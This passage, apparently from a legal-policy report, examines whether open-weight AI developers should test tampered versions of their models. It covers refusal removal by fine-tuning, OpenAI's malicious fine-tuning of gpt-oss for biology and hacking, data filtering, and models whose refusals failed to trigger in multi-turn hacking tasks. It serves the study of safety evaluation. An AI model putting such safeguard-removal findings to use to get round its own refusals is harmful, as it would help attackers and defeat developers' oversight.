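All 21 models had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion weights without added defences, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Some of the models were not very safe to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after it. The most effective attack averaged 0.84, but plain retraining on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so an attacker gains little from choosing the best method. In a smaller trial, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on a few dozen examples, which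 suggests that size offers no protection.

When the team dropped the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Such a model would comply with almost any request, but its answers would be of little use. A developer that reports only how often an altered model complies could therefore overstate the danger. Even with the limit, the harmfulness score reflects how convincing an answer is, and a convincing answer about explosives may still be wrong.

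None of the defences held against determined tampering. One of the five ready-made defended models, which used a method called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended original. The team also applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

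The defences worked better against milder tampering. When the attacker was limited to a short training run in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful, one of two defences tuned against that attack cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, although it achieved much less on a Llama model. The harmless-data attacks also did less damage to the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they produced an average score of 0.35, against 0.85 for the malicious attacks. These results suggest that refusals can be made to survive a customer's ordinary fine-tuning, which strengthens the comparison with the shield in *Hoover*.

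### What prompting misses

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation for these failures from Jain and colleagues (2023): fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's underlying abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more fine-tuning on a relevant task can bring the hidden abilities back. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, so the same should apply to it.

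Testers who only send prompts to the released checkpoint are mostly testing the safeguards around the model's capabilities. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testers should also change the model itself. O'Brien and colleagues report that, of the defences the paper compared, the most resistant was circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. They also cite the paper among studies in which existing defences failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and several hundred is a short training run.

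CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the model's refusals in place and describes the results as a lower bound, because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. A developer that tests only the released checkpoint also gets a lower bound, but it needs an estimate closer to the most its model might do for an attacker.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals only hide a model's dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

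Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms drawn from a collection of hazardous biology papers and flagged any document containing at least two. This step cleared more than 90 per cent of documents with almost no computing. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then selected which of the flagged documents to exclude. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model. In the stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training data.

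The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks and much worse on questions about hazardous biology. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on biothreat-related text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this training. That is more than ten times what the best defences added after training had withstood.

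This is the strongest published result for a safeguard built into open weights, but it has limits. The models were small, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered version answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice test, where guessing would score a quarter. The test uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The 300 million tokens are also less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train each model, so a well-funded attacker could train on far more.

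Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggest that success may depend on how a developer implements it. They think filtering suits whole fields of science better than narrow topics or general behaviors such as refusing requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. Filtering had removed particular facts but not the ability to read a technical paper and reason from it. Circuit breaking helped here, and the researchers found that it complemented filtering. But none of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

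A model can therefore pass a fine-tuning test and fail a test with tools. Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of its training data, fine-tunes the model on that material as a test, finds that it still answers badly, and publishes the weights. The developer has learned that an attacker can't cheaply teach the model the missing material, but not what happens when an attacker removes the refusals and connects the model to a library of scientific papers. That attack takes less money and expertise than the one the developer tested.

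### Versions with added tools

Adding tools to a model takes ordinary programming skill, and often just means installing existing software. No one can count these versions, because connecting a model to a browser or a code editor creates no altered file. People also normally use recent models with tools. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.2 as a model built for long tasks, few of which a model can do without tools.

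A model's refusals may give little protection once it has tools, even if nobody has removed them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused in ten agent tasks that required it to use tools over many turns to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to CAISI, the safeguards respond to requests that sound malicious, and nothing in the agent tasks did. A developer that had tested the model only in question-and-answer form would have concluded that its safeguards worked fairly well.

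The next version, GLM-5.3, was more capable. In Anthropic's tests, as Vonk reports them, it built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had declined to release generally because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. In the US centre's own tests, which gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts, GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models. In another session, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of attacks with 20 minutes of human attention. The computing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

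### Versions trained in dangerous skills

Training image generators for a harmful purpose is already routine. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A company that releases an image generator without considering such modifications would be ignoring a well-known problem in its industry.

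There is less evidence for language models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier work showing that cybercriminals increasingly run their services on uncensored models. Stokel-Walker found several models on Hugging Face whose uploaders advertised them for offensive hacking. The makers of one, derived from GLM-5.3, say it produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face removed a similar model in early October 2026 but left others up.

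Advertising of this kind is weak evidence that the uploaders trained the model in a new skill. GLM-5.3 could already write attack code, so removing its refusals might account for everything they describe. An evaluator could test this by comparing the advertised model with a copy of GLM-5.3 changed only to remove its refusals.

In biology, the best-documented example is the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained. To make a similar version, an outside attacker would need scarce data as well as money, and someone able to assemble the data may have less need of the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data makes this harder still, at least if the results from *Deep Ignorance* carry over to larger models.

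### From near-certain to speculative

The table ranks the altered versions by how confidently a developer releasing a capable language model in late 2026 should expect them.

| Altered version | Who could make it | Evidence that people do | How foreseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | Anyone with a laptop for small models; a few thousand dollars of computing for large ones | Thousands of public copies, some within days of a release | Near-certain |
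| Tools added, with or without refusals | Anyone who can install or write ordinary software | Developers promote this use, but nobody can count it | Near-certain for tools alone; very likely in combination |
| Refusals weakened by accident | Any firm that fine-tunes a model | Laboratory results from Hossain and colleagues | Very likely, though often mild |
| Modest training in a harmful skill | People with some expertise and suitable data | Common for image models; uploaders' own claims for hacking | Likely for hacking, doubtful for biology |
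| Large retraining by a well-funded group | A group with experts, scarce data and a million dollars or more | OpenAI's own test version | Speculative |

Some of these rankings are debatable. Tool access alone could come first, since it is part of the intended use. It ranks below refusal removal because the more dangerous version combines the two, and the public evidence for that combination is indirect. However, connecting a downloaded model without refusals to a search engine takes very little extra effort, so a developer that expects refusal removal should also expect users to add tools to the altered model.

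The order also depends on the model and the date. Few people would train a small, weak model for hacking when better ones are free. Alterations also become easier over time. In about two years, removing refusals went from specialist work to a few minutes on a laptop, and modest training in a dangerous science could become easier in the same way.

"Speculative" here means unlikely. A developer still couldn't be excused for never having thought of the attack, because OpenAI described that attacker in a public paper in 2025. A developer that skips the test would do better to argue that the attack is improbable and the test expensive than that the attack was unforeseeable.

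## How OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss

OpenAI published that paper on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In it, Wallace and colleagues introduced malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which a developer fine-tunes its own model as an attacker would, then measures what the result can do. They asked whether gpt-oss was more capable in dangerous fields than models people could already use, and how much an attacker could increase its abilities after release.

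OpenAI altered only the larger, more capable gpt-oss model, starting from a near-final checkpoint rather than the exact file it published. OpenAI expected the two versions to have similar abilities, but because they differ, the scores in the paper and in OpenAI's model card are not exactly comparable.

### The assumed attacker

The team assumed a skilled attacker with specialist data, a seven-figure computing budget and a good set-up for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces many answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Such an attacker could do a lot of extra training on gpt-oss but could not build a model like it from scratch.

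Expertise probably matters more here than money. OpenAI spent 2.1 million processor-hours training gpt-oss-120b, which would cost roughly $4 million at about $2 an hour, the price implied by Anthropic's figures for altering GLM-5.3. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so building such a model from scratch would cost far more. Still, the attacker in the study is closer to a small AI company than to a lone extremist.

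To play this attacker, the team used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Few outsiders have anything comparable. The team published only an outline of the method and kept the altered weights private to avoid helping real attackers, so outsiders can't check the scores by rerunning the tests on the same altered models.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI first put the model through an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0 per cent. After light adjustment of the training settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

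In the model card, OpenAI says it had already made helpful-only versions of other recent models in the same way, most recently of ChatGPT agent, a hosted product from July 2025. A developer with that experience needs little new research to test an open-weight model without its refusals. If such a developer made helpful-only versions only of its hosted models, a claimant would naturally ask why it had not done the same for its open-weight model.

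### Training in biology

The second step was to make the model better at biology. The team gave it more practice with a web browser, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. They added public question sets in biology and chemistry, along with some of OpenAI's own data, part of which came from work with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in dangerous biological agents.

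In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team therefore used o3, a more capable OpenAI model with unpublished weights, to insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot the errors.

OpenAI ran four tests of its own on the altered model. Gryphon Free Response consists of long written questions about creating a biological threat. A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model has to identify what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in this study, has similar questions about procedures that scientists had used themselves and nobody had put online.

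The table gives the scores Wallace and colleagues reported, in per cent. The rivals are three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), and the table shows only the best rival score on each test.

| Version | Gryphon Free Response | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released gpt-oss, no browser | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
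| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browser added | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browser and biology training added | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Best rival, no browser | 76.8 | 74.6 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browser | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

The fully altered model beat the experts on the Gryphon questions but scored well below them on both tests of laboratory mistakes, even though the team had trained it for such tasks. A high Gryphon score means that written answers matched a detailed marking scheme. It does not show that a novice could carry out what they describe.

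The altered model also scored below o3 on most of the tests. The paper's text puts the altered model one point ahead on tacit knowledge, but the paper's chart and the model card both show o3 slightly ahead. The altered model clearly led the other open-weight models only on TroubleshootingBench. Two of those models scored slightly higher than it did on the Gryphon questions, though within the margin of error.

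SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of new biotechnology, ran four further tests. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Their stand-in for DeepSeek with browsing was a Perplexity research product that reportedly runs on DeepSeek R1.

The altered model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the stand-in on three of the tests but about 8 points lower on the fourth, which covers virology. Its average lead across all four was only about one point.

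SecureBio's tests also suggest that the extra biology training achieved little. The version with a browser but without this training averaged about a point higher than the version with both. On OpenAI's own tests, however, the training raised scores by 0.3 to 4.6 points. The biology training was the most laborious part of the attack, yet it added much less than the parts that almost anyone could copy. Richer training data might have added more.

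### What a test of the released checkpoint would have missed

A developer that tested only the released model would have seen reassuring results on the ordinary safety tests, as well as the zero on the Gryphon questions. OpenAI reports that the released model avoided unsafe answers to 98 or 99 per cent of prompts containing known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals.

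Removing the refusals raised the Gryphon score from 0 to 62.5. The browser then added 4.4 points and the biology training another 4.6. Almost nine-tenths of the increase therefore came from removing the refusals, which is the alteration developers should most expect.

On the other three tests, the released model did about as well as the version without refusals, because the questions are harmless in themselves and it answered them. Its results were misleading mainly on the test that asked most directly about biological threats, where a wrong estimate matters most. Testing without a browser would also have understated the model's tacit knowledge, since browsing raised that score by more than 8 points.

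A tester can sometimes get around refusals without changing any weights. The rival models also refused some Gryphon questions, and the team got answers from them with jailbreaks and repeated sampling. But if a model resists the known jailbreaks, as gpt-oss did, a tester could easily mistake its refusals for a lack of knowledge.

### Training in hacking

For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, some at high-school or college level and some not classified by level, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. The model had a browser and a command-line terminal with standard security tools. Solutions to many of the challenges are online, so the team used o3 to list websites that contained them, blocked those sites, and saw no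 cheating.

OpenAI also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attacker has to link several steps together. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. The team had no human scores for comparison but expected that a security professional could solve all five.

The training made little difference. The altered model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card's results, it scored 3 points below o3. Without hints, every model scored 0 per cent on the cyber ranges. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but OpenAI says in the model card that no model solved any of the ranges even with hints.

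OpenAI gave several explanations for the small gain. The original model had never refused these challenges, so removing its refusals could reveal nothing new. The altered model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, mishandling its tools or giving up too early on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and a little more training on hacking puzzles did not fix these problems.

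A test of the released checkpoint would therefore have given nearly the right answer in this field but a badly wrong one in biology. A developer can't safely assume in advance which case applies, and testing one version without refusals is a fairly direct way to find out.

The team also trained the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither these nor the other methods they tried raised scores by more than 4 percentage points.

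An attacker can also simply try again. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model that fails once is likely to fail again in the same way, so the team used a modified formula:

success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The exponent α reflects how similar the attempts are to one another. If α were 0.5, 400 attempts would count as only 20 independent ones. The team fitted the formula to its results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set.

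The team calls this a naive estimate. How reassuring it is depends on the target. An attacker using private machines to search public code for flaws could make hundreds of attempts, as the team concedes, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

### How the results entered the release decision

OpenAI judges severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that defines a "High" level of capability in each of several fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had placed o3 below High but had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology since July 2025.

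OpenAI's argument for release had two parts. First, the altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, which was itself below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below High in both biology and hacking. Second, OpenAI decided that the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, since on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

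The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI says the results for these newer models confirmed that gpt-oss was not a significant advance. gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance if it had been released a few months earlier. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

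Wallace and colleagues wrote in the 2025 paper that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract of the later conference version, they made the more modest claim that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release was limited. The altered model stayed below the threshold, so OpenAI never had to make a hard choice based on the tests.

### Weak points in the argument

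OpenAI says in the model card that its results on the professional hacking challenges are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or other methods could raise them substantially. The paper's scores are therefore not a true worst case, despite its title.

When comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models, the team gave only gpt-oss extra training and tested the others mostly without a browser. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models. They say that they lacked the capacity to retrain every model, and that most of the differences in testing favoured gpt-oss, so a model that still scored higher was probably more capable.

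This is a good reply to the question of whether gpt-oss added much to what was already available, but it doesn't show whether the altered gpt-oss was dangerous in itself. If anything, it means the open-weight models already released were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

The scaffolding was also simple, little more than a browser or a terminal. Wallace and colleagues cite other research in which systems that track progress and delegate tasks to several agents did better. One of OpenAI's outside reviewers urged it to use "best-of-N" scaffolding, which generates several answers and selects the best, in all the tests. OpenAI declined, saying it had tried something similar in part of the study and expected little benefit from doing more. Its trial covered one technique in hacking, so it provides little evidence about biology or more elaborate systems.

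The training data also limited the tests, because the sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for instance, covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI responds that collecting such data takes careful work by experts, and that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the sets it used. This argument is persuasive for novices but less persuasive for the attacker OpenAI had assumed, who can collect specialist data and has a large budget.

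The team did not try to restore the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training set, and they accept that doing so might add more capability than reinforcement learning did. They point out, however, that OpenAI had cut some of the biology data by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. Once the team had removed the refusals from both models, they scored about the same on biology. This suggests that the missing data mattered little and that an attacker would gain little by restoring it. The evidence is indirect, and retraining gpt-oss on the missing data would have been a better test.

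OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement, the third field in its framework, which covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. It did test the released model and a version without refusals, and found both clearly short of High. Wallace and colleagues argue that the model was far from the threshold and had already been trained extensively on similar tasks, so a little more training would hardly matter. The small gains from the hacking training support that argument. A developer that leaves out a test for a stated and plausible reason is in a better position than one that never considered the test.

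A more basic problem is that most of the biology questions are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. They test steps where a would-be attacker is likely to get stuck. OpenAI acknowledges this, and adds that some margins of error are several percentage points wide. The scores can be used to rank models roughly, but not to determine how much a particular novice would gain from using one.

### METR's review

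OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise its method before it ran the final experiments: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour.

METR (2025) later published an account of its part. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Of the 17, seven were about bringing out more of the model's abilities, six were for additional tests, three were requests for information and one was for a safeguard.

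METR's review improved the study. METR asked for biology training data closer to ProtocolQA, so OpenAI added the set of procedures with deliberate errors. METR also asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI fixed a version of the test that had overstated the models' performance, then retested all the models. At METR's request, OpenAI also separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by a lack of ability. Readers need that separation to see how much of the Gryphon increase came from removing refusals.

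Counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted differ slightly. According to METR, OpenAI indicated that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the rows of METR's table add up to 8. METR rates five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed, and counting the sixth would bring the total to 9. The model card gives only a combined figure for all the reviewers, 11 of 22.

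In its sixth urgent request, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement from test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR hopes OpenAI will open its thresholds to outside scrutiny.

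The missing thresholds matter because how the altered model compares with experts depends on which human baseline OpenAI uses. On tacit knowledge, the model scored 75.7 per cent, below the 80 per cent reached by taking the experts' most common answer to each question but above the 63 per cent scored by an expert at the 80th percentile. It scored far above the experts on the Gryphon questions and below them on the two tests of laboratory mistakes.

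The case for calling the model safe enough therefore rested heavily on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory mistakes. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests. One reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

This was defensible, since an attacker who can't correct a failed experiment may get no further. The TroubleshootingBench results also supported it, because o3 and the altered gpt-oss both scored below the experts. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI set its thresholds sensibly, or whether it would have kept to them if the scores had been worse. In a lawsuit, a claimant would probably ask the court to make OpenAI disclose the thresholds.

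OpenAI would consider METR's recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights for others to build on. The start-up need not intend any harm. Someone with far less money could then remove the refusals from its version and have a more dangerous model than any OpenAI tested. The evidence in the previous section suggests this is less likely than simple refusal removal, but it is a gap in the study's claim to cover the worst case.

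METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. The reference concerned OpenAI's response on the criteria for High, the subject on which METR was least satisfied. The review is better evidence of care than OpenAI's word alone, but OpenAI controlled what the reviewers could examine and had a say in what they could publish.

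### How the comparisons have aged

The comparisons with o3 and the Chinese models date from the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. A developer that now found its altered model slightly weaker than OpenAI's latest could not conclude, as OpenAI did in 2025, that the model was below High.

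The hacking scores are just as outdated. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through an easy simulated network without help. About a year later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Chrome.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach High, and developers would then need new ways to release models safely. OpenAI uses a set of safeguards to manage the risks of GPT-5.6, but a developer that publishes the weights of a similar model can't rely on safeguards that run on the developer's own servers.

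## What other developers test and whether custom sets the standard

OpenAI's study shows that a developer can test altered versions of its model before release, but it doesn't show that others do. Lawyers call the usual practice in a trade its custom, and both sides in a negligence case often appeal to it. A developer that tested only the checkpoint it released would argue that most of its competitors did the same, while the claimant would point to the few that did more.

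### The tugs without radios

The leading American case on custom comes from shipping. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because their masters had heard the forecast. The barge owner sued the tug owner.

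In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court in New York held that a tug owner could not defend itself by showing that tug companies did not generally supply radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he said that courts must decide in the end what care requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An adequate receiver cost little, worked reasonably well and gave warnings that a tug's master could not get any other way.

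That passage is about precautions that a whole trade neglects, but Hand read the evidence as showing that some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no custom at all. The trial judge had gone further and found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs. Hand thought that where practice is divided, a court can say that those who considered a device necessary were right "and the others too slack". Practice among open-weight developers is also divided, so this part of the opinion is more useful here than the more famous passage.

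The ruling in *Hooper* covered only whether the tugs were seaworthy, but courts have long applied it to negligence generally. The American Law Institute adopted much the same rule in section 13 of its 2010 Restatement on physical and emotional harm. Under that rule, following a custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from one is evidence of carelessness, but neither settles the case. Medicine is the traditional exception, since courts have usually let doctors' customs set the standard. If courts treated AI developers like doctors, as Choi suggests they might, a developer that did what its peers do would have a nearly complete defence, even if all of them took too few precautions.

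Custom also deserves less weight when the people at risk have no influence over it. Hand refused to let the trade set its own standard even though the barge owner had a contract with the tug company and could have insisted on a radio or hired someone else. A stranger whom an attacker harms with an open-weight model had no chance to bargain with the developer.

### What developers reported up to October 2025

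The best survey of practice is by Casper and colleagues, who read the technical reports and model cards for ten popular families of open-weight models. They took the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face among those that released a general-purpose model in 2025, and chose each one's most downloaded model as of 15 October that year. Only OpenAI reported a tampering evaluation. The nine that did not report one included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and Z.ai.

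The survey also covered six image and video generators, chosen because people commonly use them for deepfakes. None of their developers reported a tampering evaluation either. This omission is harder to excuse because misuse of altered image generators is already widespread.

Other precautions specific to open weights were just as rare. None of the developers reported training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or adding a way to trace copies. Six of the ten language-model developers mentioned removing unsafe data, though some were referring to data for later safety training rather than pretraining. Several also published separate programs that screen questions and answers, but an attacker can leave these programs out.

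These findings are weaker evidence of custom than they look, because Casper and colleagues counted what developers disclosed. They stress that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Developers may have skipped the tests, run them without saying so, or lacked good methods. A court would care about what developers did, whether or not they disclosed it. A claimant could use pre-trial disclosure to learn this about the defendant, but would find it harder to get the same information from the defendant's competitors.

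The sample also includes some small models, such as LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights. A version of LLaDA without refusals might not endanger anyone. A habit of not testing weak models for catastrophic misuse is not evidence that skipping the test is reasonable for a strong one.

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. That described their sample fairly, but it is now out of date.

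### Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company that runs a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, released Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion weights, about eight times as many as gpt-oss-120b. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports testing "refusal-suppressed variants" to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) uses the same wording for a smaller model released two weeks later.

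Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a little more detail. The company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them through its tests on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are almost certainly the variants mentioned in the model cards. According to the company, the altered versions gave no new help with such tasks and performed about as well as existing open-weight models.

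Thinking Machines calls this a study of "worst-case capabilities", but it describes only removing refusals and does not mention further training in biology or hacking, the second half of OpenAI's method. That training added little to gpt-oss, so leaving it out may not have changed the result much. Still, the test covers the attacker a developer should most expect rather than the worst one it could face.

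The company also left out most of what a reader would need to judge the result:

- It gives no scores for the altered versions and does not name the tests.
- It does not give their remaining refusal rate, so refusals may have lowered their scores.
- It does not describe the fine-tuning or the computing used.
- It does not say whether the altered versions had a browser or other tools.
- It does not name the open-weight models it compared them with on these tests.

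The model card does include safety scores for the released version, such as 98.6 per cent on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests. Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests would change this kind of score.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. One, FAR.AI, tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Thinking Machines does not say whether FAR.AI tested the altered versions or only the ordinary one. Its account is therefore good evidence that the company ran the right general kind of test, but much weaker evidence that the altered models were harmless.

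A claimant suing another developer could still usefully cite Thinking Machines, which states that a developer can't treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release. It also compares this kind of testing to crash tests for cars and credits OpenAI with the framework for fine-tuning safety. OpenAI published the method and Thinking Machines, a competitor, adopted it within a year, so a custom may be starting to form.

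The company also recommends releasing models in stages. A developer would first offer a model through its own servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. During the middle stage, the developer can see what customers fine-tune the model to do and can still cut off their access. This would supplement a tampering evaluation well, although attackers have reason to wait for the weights.

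### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company announced the model in late October 2026, and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

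*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the most detailed account of Moonshot's work on hacking. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced this to security material in the data for an intermediate stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

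Moonshot then compared the result with a build trained on the full data, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. With three attempts at each task, the unfiltered build solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0 per cent.

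The filtering therefore left most of the skill in place, and the released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved only 33.3 per cent of the same tasks, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent.

The difference between the two builds may not be reliable. The four scores match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21, but they would also fit a multiple of 21, so the size of the test is a guess. If there were 21 tasks, the unfiltered build solved two more than the filtered one, which could easily be chance, and DeepSeek's model scored between them.

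Neither Maier, Constantin nor AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) mentions any test of whether fine-tuning restores the model's hacking ability. There is some reason to think it would. The filtering that held up well in *Deep Ignorance* removed material before a model first learned it, whereas Moonshot started from an existing model and filtered only the data for later training stages. Security training material is also much easier to obtain than data on biological weapons. But OpenAI's extra training on hacking puzzles barely improved gpt-oss, so restoring the ability might be harder than it sounds.

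The unfiltered build partly fills this gap. It shows roughly what an attacker would have after undoing Moonshot's filtering, but not how much work that would take. An attacker with better data could go further. The amount of work may matter less than usual for this model, because the version anyone can download already solves four-fifths of the tasks. A claimant might do better to challenge the decision to release that version than the missing test.

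Moonshot, quoted in AsiaOne, defends that decision by saying it aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot ranks the model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a weaker test than comparing the model with other open-weight models, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did with theirs. The abilities of closed models are a poor guide to what attackers could already do, because developers can keep most attackers from using those abilities.

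### Amazon and the other large developers

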